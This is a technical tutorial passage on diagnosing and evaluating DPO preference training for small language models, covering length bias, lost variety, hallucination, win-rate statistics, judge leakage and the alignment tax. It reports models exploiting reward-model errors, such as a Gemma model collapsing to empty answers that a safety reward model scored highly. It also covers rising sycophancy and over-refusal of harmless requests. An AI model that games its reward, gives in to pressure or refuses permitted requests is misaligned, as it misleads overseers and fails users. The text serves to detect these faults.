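Switching to an earlier checkpoint needs no further training if the team has saved one. The team can next try a lower learning rate, since Lambert recalls that DPO needed "surprisingly low learning rates" before it worked well. Raising beta also limits how far the model moves from the reference model, but *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that beta multiplies the gradient as well. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the gradient five times as large at the start of training. The Adam optimizer cancels much of a constant factor like this, but an added SFT term still becomes weaker relative to the DPO loss, so the team may have to retune that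 term's weight.

A low beta doesn't always cause over-optimization, since 0.01 worked best for Mahadik and colleagues' Qwen3 models. The Pythia results come from older models and one task, so they are better evidence for checking small models early than for using a particular beta.

SFT can over-optimize too. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), an already post-trained model's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7 percent to 33.7 percent after three epochs of SFT on UltraFeedback answers, then fell to 24.0 percent after ten. The paper suggests that many of those answers, which came from 2023 models, were worse than the model's own. If so, the decline has a limit, because SFT can only pull a model toward its demonstrations, whereas DPO has no such target to stop at.

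### Answers that keep getting longer

If chosen answers are usually longer than rejected ones, a model can lower the DPO loss by writing longer answers. SFT on the same chosen answers would normally bring the model close to their average length, but DPO can push it well past that. Similarly, the model in Geng and colleagues' experiment went from three bold sections to 81.

Small models seem especially prone to this. Rafailov and colleagues sampled answers to new prompts and checked how well an answer's length predicted its gain in log-probability since the reference model:

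$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \text{error}.$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens and γ is the gain per token. If γ is 0.02, an answer that is 100 tokens longer than another gains an extra 2, which multiplies its likelihood relative to the shorter answer by about seven. Length explained much more of the gain in the 1B model than in the 2.8B and 6.9B models. It also explained more when a tight KL constraint left the model little room to change. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features of the data, such as length.

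Preference fine-tuning can make answers longer or shorter, depending on the data. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) reports answers 3 percent longer than the initial model's after training on UltraFeedback and 3 percent shorter after training on HelpSteer2. A team should therefore compare the average answer length at each checkpoint with the averages for the SFT checkpoint and the chosen answers, and count how many answers reach the token limit.

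Win rates adjusted for length help show whether the extra text is useful. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, offline DPO won 54.1 percent of raw comparisons with an older GPT-4 model but 66.4 percent after adjustment, so its gains didn't come from long answers. The paper also tests Direct Nash Optimization, an existing method that repeatedly collects new comparisons. Its raw win rates against the same opponent were higher than its adjusted ones, but the adjusted rate still rose every round, so length can explain only part of its improvement.

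Balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers is the most direct remedy for overlong answers, but it means discarding some pairs. Length-normalized DPO keeps all the pairs but needs a different beta. A short round of SFT afterward can also help, and Pang and colleagues credit the SFT stage in their method with counteracting overlong answers. None of these prevents over-optimization in general. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the 2.8B model's training, its win rate still rose and then fell, and it did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL divergence.

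### Answers that all sound the same

After preference training, a model may give nearly the same answer every time. The squeezing effect is one cause. In the example with tokens A to D, the chance that two samples are the same token rises from 54 to 77 percent after one training step that lowers D's probability.

The KL penalty does little to prevent this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that DPO uses the reverse KL divergence, which favors concentrating probability on a few high-reward answers, whereas the forward divergence favors covering all plausible ones. Suppose the reference model gives two good answers half the time each, and the trained model gives the second only once in a thousand tries. The reverse divergence, averaged over the trained model's answers, is 0.69, while the forward divergence, averaged over the reference model's answers, is 2.8. If the second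 answer becomes another thousand times rarer, the forward divergence rises to 6.2 but the reverse divergence stays at 0.69, so DPO adds almost no further penalty as the answer disappears.

SFT is less likely to drop good answers, because its loss becomes very large when the model gives a demonstration almost no probability. It can still narrow the range of a model's answers if all the demonstrations come from one teacher with a uniform style, or if training runs for many epochs on a small dataset.

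Concentrating probability on fewer responses can help when there is a right answer. This may explain why Cai and colleagues' 7B student gave more accurate random samples after DPO against a 0.5B model's mistakes than after DPO against its own. The student was unlikely to make the smaller model's mistakes. DPO also doesn't always narrow the range of responses. On Olmo 3, it increased the number of mathematics problems the model could solve at least once in 32 tries.

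To check for lost variety, a team can sample ten answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts from both the SFT checkpoint and the preference-tuned model, using the same sampling settings, then compare how many answers share an opening sentence and how often phrases repeat within an answer. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, requires no retraining but lets more errors through. If that isn't enough, the team can retrain with a higher beta or with chosen answers from more sources, though this may lose some of the gain in average quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also describes f-DPO, a version of DPO that lets developers replace the reverse KL divergence with one that spreads probability more widely.

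### Confident statements the model has no basis for

An accurate chosen answer can still teach a small model to invent facts. Suppose a demonstration gives 1987 as the year a local museum opened, and the model has never encountered that date. The model assigns "1987" a probability of 0.02 and divides the rest among other years and vaguer wording. SFT pushes "1987" up with strength 0.98 and pushes everything else down, including any admission that the model doesn't know. The date helps only with questions about this museum, but the habit of naming a year carries over to other questions.

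Ren and Sutherland base their hypothesis about invented facts on a related effect in their SFT runs. As the model learned the answers to its training questions, it also gave steadily more probability to answering one question with the answer to another. They measured these probabilities but not false statements in the model's output, so the link to invented facts is unproven.

DPO, like SFT, can teach a model to state details it doesn't know. If the chosen answer gives an unfamiliar date and the rejected one admits uncertainty, DPO also makes the admission less likely, so such pairs should teach the habit more strongly than SFT does. If both answers contain equally specific dates, the pair does little to teach the model whether to give one. Labelers may not catch the problem. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024) notes that human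 preferences often overlook factual accuracy. The smallest InstructGPT model's slightly lower score on TruthfulQA is an early example.

To find risky training answers, a team can turn the main facts in each answer into questions, sample ten replies to each question from the SFT checkpoint, and check them. If the model never gets a fact right, it probably hasn't learned it. The team can then remove the fact from the training answer, put it in the prompt, or mark as preferred an answer that acknowledges the missing knowledge. Too many of these acknowledgments will make the model decline questions it can answer, so the data should also include answers that plainly state facts the model has learned.

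After training, the sign of hallucination is a precise name, date or figure that changes from one sample to the next. Summaries are easier to check, because every claim should have support in the source. *TrueBrief* (2026) builds preference pairs for small models by inserting controlled errors into summaries. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), a detector instead finds unsupported claims in draft discharge instructions, the model corrects them, and DPO trains it to prefer the corrected text, so that it needs no extra revision step in use. The method depends on a good detector, because DPO can't correct errors that the detector misses.

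### Where to start

| Sign | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers lose probability and output gets worse | The two answers in many pairs are too alike | Remove near-duplicate pairs |
| Safety training lowers the refusal rate | Many pairs contain two refusals | Keep pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer |
| The win rate falls while the loss improves | Over-optimization | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then lower the learning rate |
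| Answers grow longer than the chosen ones | Length predicts the label | Balance lengths within the dataset |
| Samples repeat phrases or sound alike | Probability has collected on a few favorite tokens | Test an earlier checkpoint, then raise beta |
| Answers contain precise but unsupported details | Training answers contain facts the model doesn't know | Put those facts in the prompt or remove them |

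## Measuring what was gained and what was lost

A finished model can score well for reasons that have little to do with the preference comparisons. It may have been good before preference training, the chosen answers may have helped on their own, or the judge may favor its style. A few extra training runs can separate these explanations, provided the team tests every model on prompts it didn't use for training or choosing settings.

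### Baselines for a claim about preferences

| Model to compare with | What a clear win over it rules out |
|---|---|
| The SFT checkpoint where preference training began | The model was already this good |
| The same checkpoint after further SFT on the chosen answers, for the same number of steps | Imitating the chosen answers, or simply training longer, would have done as well |
| The same checkpoint after preference training with the labels reversed | Preference training on these answers would have helped whichever one won |

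The second baseline tests whether comparisons add anything to imitation. If DPO runs through 24,000 pairs in batches of 64, it takes 375 steps, so the SFT run should also take 375 steps, on the chosen answers from the same batches. The SFT run needs its own learning rate, though, because at a rate suited to preference training it might hardly change the model.

Geng and colleagues trained an 8B Llama to prefer its own answers to a 3B model's. As a control, they repeated the training with the labels reversed, keeping the text and the amount of training the same. On AlpacaEval, the correct labels raised the score from 24.9 to 25.7 and the reversed labels lowered it to 22.9, as one would expect if the labels mattered. On BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, the score fell from 72.7 to 71.4 with the correct labels and to 72.1 with the reversed ones, so the small loss probably came from something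 other than the direction of the preference.

A team should compare both versions with the SFT checkpoint, not just with each other. Reversed labels can make the model worse, in which case the gap between the two versions exaggerates the benefit of the correct labels. In this experiment, the two versions' overall averages differed by 1.1 points, but the version trained on correct labels was only 0.4 points better than the SFT checkpoint.

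### Win rates and their margins of error

AlpacaEval's win rates come from 805 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. For each prompt, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

If a model wins a share *p* of *n* independent comparisons, the 95 percent interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

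A win rate of 55 percent on 805 prompts has a standard error of 1.75 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 51.6 to 58.4 percent. The model is probably better than its opponent, but the advantage could be slight. With 100 prompts, the interval would run from about 45 to 65 percent, and the model might be worse.

A test of 805 prompts has roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 percent. Detecting a win rate of 52 percent with the same reliability would take about 4,900 prompts. Small differences on a leaderboard are even less certain, because each score has its own margin of error. If two models win 55 and 52 percent of the time against the same opponent, the margin of error on the 3-point difference is nearly 5 points when the errors are independent. It is usually better to compare the two models directly, or at least to analyze their scores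 prompt by prompt.

Tests of very small models are often much smaller than this. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes using DPO on Qwen3-0.6B to make its writing sound more like speech. In 24 held-out comparisons, the trained model won 18, lost 2 and tied 4. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate was 83 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 71 to 94 percent. This is good evidence of an improvement but only a rough estimate of its size.

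These intervals cover only the uncertainty from which prompts happened to be in the test. They don't cover bias in the judge or variation between training runs. To measure the variation between runs, a team with the budget should train each version with at least three random seeds.

The win rate also depends on the opponent. On AlpacaEval, Alpaca 7B, an old model, won only 2.6 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, equivalent to about 21 prompts. For a small model, the SFT checkpoint is a more informative opponent because it is closer in quality.

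### Adjusting for length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested how easily a model could raise its win rate by writing more. They asked one version of GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, then compared those answers with its ordinary ones. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9 percent, and the detailed answers 64.3 percent.

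They therefore fitted a formula that separates the effect of length from that of the model. In simplified notation, the probability that the tested model wins on prompt *x* is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta \ell}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right).$$

Here θ is the model's general advantage, Δℓ is how much longer its answer is than the opponent's, *s* is the spread of these differences, and γ<sub>*x*</sub> is the difficulty of the prompt. The other two letters are fitted weights. The tanh function levels off, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. To get the length-controlled win rate, the software sets Δℓ to zero and averages the result over all prompts.

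Suppose the fit gives θ = 0.1 and φ = 0.4, the model's answers are always longer by *s*, and prompt difficulty has no effect. The length term is then about 0.3. The raw win rate is 60 percent, but the length-controlled win rate is 52.5 percent, so most of the apparent advantage came from length.

The adjustment narrowed the range for GPT-4 Turbo to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. But length can still affect the result. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one 8B model's adjusted score varied between 23 and 29 percent when only the requested length changed. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the formula can't reliably estimate the effect of length for a model whose answers are all long or all short.

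A team should publish the raw and adjusted win rates with the average answer lengths. It can also recompute the win rate using only pairs of similar length. In the Qwen3-0.6B experiment, this left 16 pairs and lowered the win rate from 83 to 77 percent, so length doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement.

### Why the training judge needs a second examiner

If the same judge labels the training pairs and grades the finished model, the model can learn the judge's quirks and get a higher score for them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured a related problem by training copies of Mistral 7B on data from different AI models, then having those models judge the copies against each other.

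They score this bias by taking a judge's win rate for its own student, subtracting the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, and dividing the result by that average. If GPT-4o gave its student 62 percent of the wins and Gemini gave the same student 38 percent, the average would be 50 percent and the score would be 12/50, or 24 percent. The score they found was 23.6 percent after SFT on answers written by GPT-4o and Gemini, but only 5.2 percent when the two judges supplied just preference labels for DPO.

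Training a model with DPO on a judge's labels therefore carries less of this risk than training it to imitate the judge's answers, at least for this pair of judges. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no such bias even after SFT. But in SFT experiments with several model families, the smallest students, at 1 to 3 billion parameters, had the highest bias scores. The researchers suggest that small models mostly pick up repeated surface features such as format. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the bias between GPT-4o and Gemini fell by about half.

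A weak judge can cause much more damage. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters with online DPO. They used the same reward model both to label the answers and to compute the win rate over the SFT checkpoint. In one run, they trained Gemma 2B to be harmless, using a reward model designed for safety.

| Training step | Average answer length (characters) | Empty answers | Win rate over SFT |
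|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 205.8 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97.2 | 1 of 16 | not given |
| 200 | 58.6 | 10 of 16 | not given |
| 300 | 4.0 | 15 of 16 | not given |
| 500 and later | 0.0 | 16 of 16 | above 70% |

An empty answer contains nothing harmful, so the reward model scored it higher than most of the SFT checkpoint's answers. Anyone reading a few samples would have noticed the problem by step 200. Qwen3-1.7B failed less visibly. With an older, weaker reward model, its win rate reached 98 percent while its average on seven standard benchmarks fell by 5.3 points. With a stronger reward model, its win rate was 61 percent, but the benchmark average rose by 1.2 points.

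One early precaution was to train a language model against one reward model and test it with another. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. The two reward models' scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model was exploiting errors in the first.

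A team without enough human comparisons to split can use a judge from a different model family, ideally one that supplied neither answers nor labels. Adding more AI judges helps less than adding independent ones would, because AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.17 between judges' errors. At that correlation, five judges are worth about three independent ones. People should therefore judge at least a sample of the final comparisons without knowing which model wrote each answer.

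### The alignment tax

Alignment training can make a model worse at other tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax. Bai and colleagues gave the best-known early evidence that the tax depends on model size. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters with human feedback and tested them on knowledge, common sense and reading. After this training, the small models did worse, while the 13B and 52B models did better when the prompt contained no worked examples and about the same when it did. Results on programming tasks followed a similar pattern.

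The experiment doesn't prove that this loss is unavoidable for small models. People gave feedback mostly on answers from 52B models, so the data suited large models better. The multiple-choice format, which listed the options in the prompt, also tended to lower small models' scores. And these models had far less pretraining than current models of the same size.

More recent results show that the loss also depends on the model and the amount of preference data. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained two instruction-tuned models with DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. They measured the average change on five benchmarks covering knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics.

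| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | −5.42 | −1.49 |
| A random 5% | −1.08 | −0.70 |
| 5% selected for low risk | −0.93 | −0.13 |

Most of Llama's improvement came from using fewer pairs. Selection mattered more for how well the model learned to rank the harmless answer above the harmful one. Its ranking accuracy rose by 7.0 points with the random pairs, 8.7 with the full dataset, and 10.8 with the selected pairs. The selection favored pairs whose answers had similar lengths and probabilities per token before training, and whose wording differed from that of general tasks.

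A win rate alone would not show such losses. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), DPO with a beta of 0.01 had the highest win rate but scored 1.5 percent lower on general benchmarks than the method the paper introduces. Averages can also hide losses. In Sinha and colleagues' DPO run on SmolLM3-3B, the MT-Bench average barely changed, but the writing score fell from 3.80 to 2.90 while reasoning rose from 5.35 to 5.80. Each category has only about ten graded turns, so a team should test writing on many more prompts before drawing a conclusion from this result.

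### One model, three tasks and eight runs

Ye Yuan's November 2026 study, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, shows how uneven the loss can be within a single model. Yuan started from a Qwen3.5-4B checkpoint trained with SFT on 862 examples about company filings. In 200 of the 647 preference pairs, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool. In the other 447, the preferred answer was a long analysis, and the rejected answer was a shorter version without its figures and dates.

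Yuan trained the model for 180 steps using LoRA and length-normalized DPO with an added SFT term. He repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested each resulting model on 160 questions per task. The three tasks were to extract a company's stock symbol, the section and the date from a filing, to write a structured tool call, and to assign one of five labels to a request.

| Task | Accuracy before (%) | Average after (%) | Change | 90% interval across runs | 90% interval across questions |
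|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| Tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Labeling | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

Labeling got much worse in every run, with final accuracy between 49 and 77 percent. Accuracy had already fallen by 8.6 points after 20 steps. Midway through training, the model gave invalid labels for about 20 percent of requests, often plausible inventions such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. By the end, that share had fallen to 11 percent, while the share of valid but wrong labels had risen to 26 percent. Checking only the format would have made the model appear to be recovering.

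Extraction had the opposite problem, because accuracy only appeared to collapse. At the same midpoint, strict matching gave an average accuracy of 61.6 percent because the model often wrote "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8 percent. Answer format also distorted Li's mathematics scores, so a team should read a sample of the answers marked wrong before believing a sudden drop. The change in format is a real fault if another program needs the exact text "Item 1", though a line of code can fix it.

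### Testing whether an ability survived

An ordinary significance test checks whether a change is larger than chance would explain. A nonsignificant result can mean that the ability survived or that the test was too small to detect the loss. Suppose a model answers 70 of 80 questions correctly before training and 68 of another 80 afterward. The drop of 2.5 points isn't significant, but the 90 percent interval runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 6, so the result doesn't show that the ability was unharmed.

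Equivalence testing requires evidence that nothing important changed. The team decides in advance how large a change it can tolerate in either direction, and it may claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within those limits. The usual 90 percent interval corresponds to two tests at the 5 percent level, one to rule out too large a loss and one to rule out too large a gain.

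Yuan set the limit at 5 points, or 8 of the 160 questions, before starting the main experiment. A task passed if the interval across runs, the interval across questions, and at least seven of the eight individual runs all stayed within that limit. Extraction passed, but tool calls narrowly failed because the interval across questions reached −5.31. That interval also excludes zero, so the model did get worse at tool calls, though the drop may or may not matter to users. Someone whose product makes thousands of tool calls a day might well have set a tighter limit.

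The results come from one model, three tasks in one field and synthetic pairs whose two answers were easy to tell apart. Extraction may have held up partly because many of its test questions involved companies and filing sections that also appeared in the preference data. The labeling task may have suffered because its short outputs were so different from the long preferred answers, but three tasks are too few to establish that.

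The study lacks both a run without the SFT term and the second baseline in the table above, further SFT on the chosen answers. That baseline would be particularly useful here because the original SFT data included 130 labeling examples and the preference data had none, so more training on long answers alone might have made the model worse at producing short labels.

To copy the method, a team needs only a few hundred questions for each ability the product depends on, including abilities the preference data doesn't cover, and a limit on how much loss it will accept in each. The team should test the version it will deploy, because results from one format may not hold in another. Yuan's models had an average margin of about 7.1 in the 4-bit format used for training, but 2.95 with the original 16-bit weights.

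### Checking safety behavior

Preference training can change how a model handles harmful requests even when safety wasn't the goal. For example, training on Geng and colleagues' general-purpose preference pairs made an 8B model easier to jailbreak. At least three behaviors need testing against the SFT checkpoint.

| Behavior | Test | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Plain requests and jailbreak versions of them | Answers that give real help |
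| Answering harmless requests | Requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process | Refusals, empty answers and evasions |
| Resisting pressure to agree | Questions with known answers, followed by an objection from the user | Correct answers that the model abandons |

The first two need to be measured together because a model can do well on either by doing badly on the other. If refusals of harmful requests rise from 85 to 95 percent while refusals of harmless ones rise from 4 to 20 percent, the model has mostly become more reluctant to answer. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and that those trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging helpfulness. Small models also had more trouble balancing the two. Giving the harmlessness data ten times as much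 weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in a 13-million-parameter reward model, but by only 1.5 percent in a 52-billion-parameter one.

Empty and irrelevant answers need their own category. In the harmlessness experiments by Oh and colleagues, a collapsed 3B Llama model was asked what naphthalene does and replied with a remark about an election. That answer is harmless, but counting it as a success would hide that the model had stopped working.

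The test should use answers the model writes. Kim and colleagues measured alignment by checking whether the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. By that measure, training on all the harmlessness pairs raised Llama's accuracy from 45 to 54 percent, but ranking two existing answers doesn't show whether the model would refuse a new request. The test also needs enough requests, because a model that gives no harmful answers to 100 of them could still give harmful answers about 3 percent of the time.

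To test for sycophancy, the team can ask the model 200 factual questions and reply to each answer with "I don't think that's right", without giving a reason. It should count how often the model abandons a correct answer and how often it corrects a wrong one. If both rates rise by about 15 points after preference training, the model has become quicker to give in, and the extra corrections don't show better judgment. The test is worth running even when the training pairs had nothing to do with opinions, as the rise in sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B showed.
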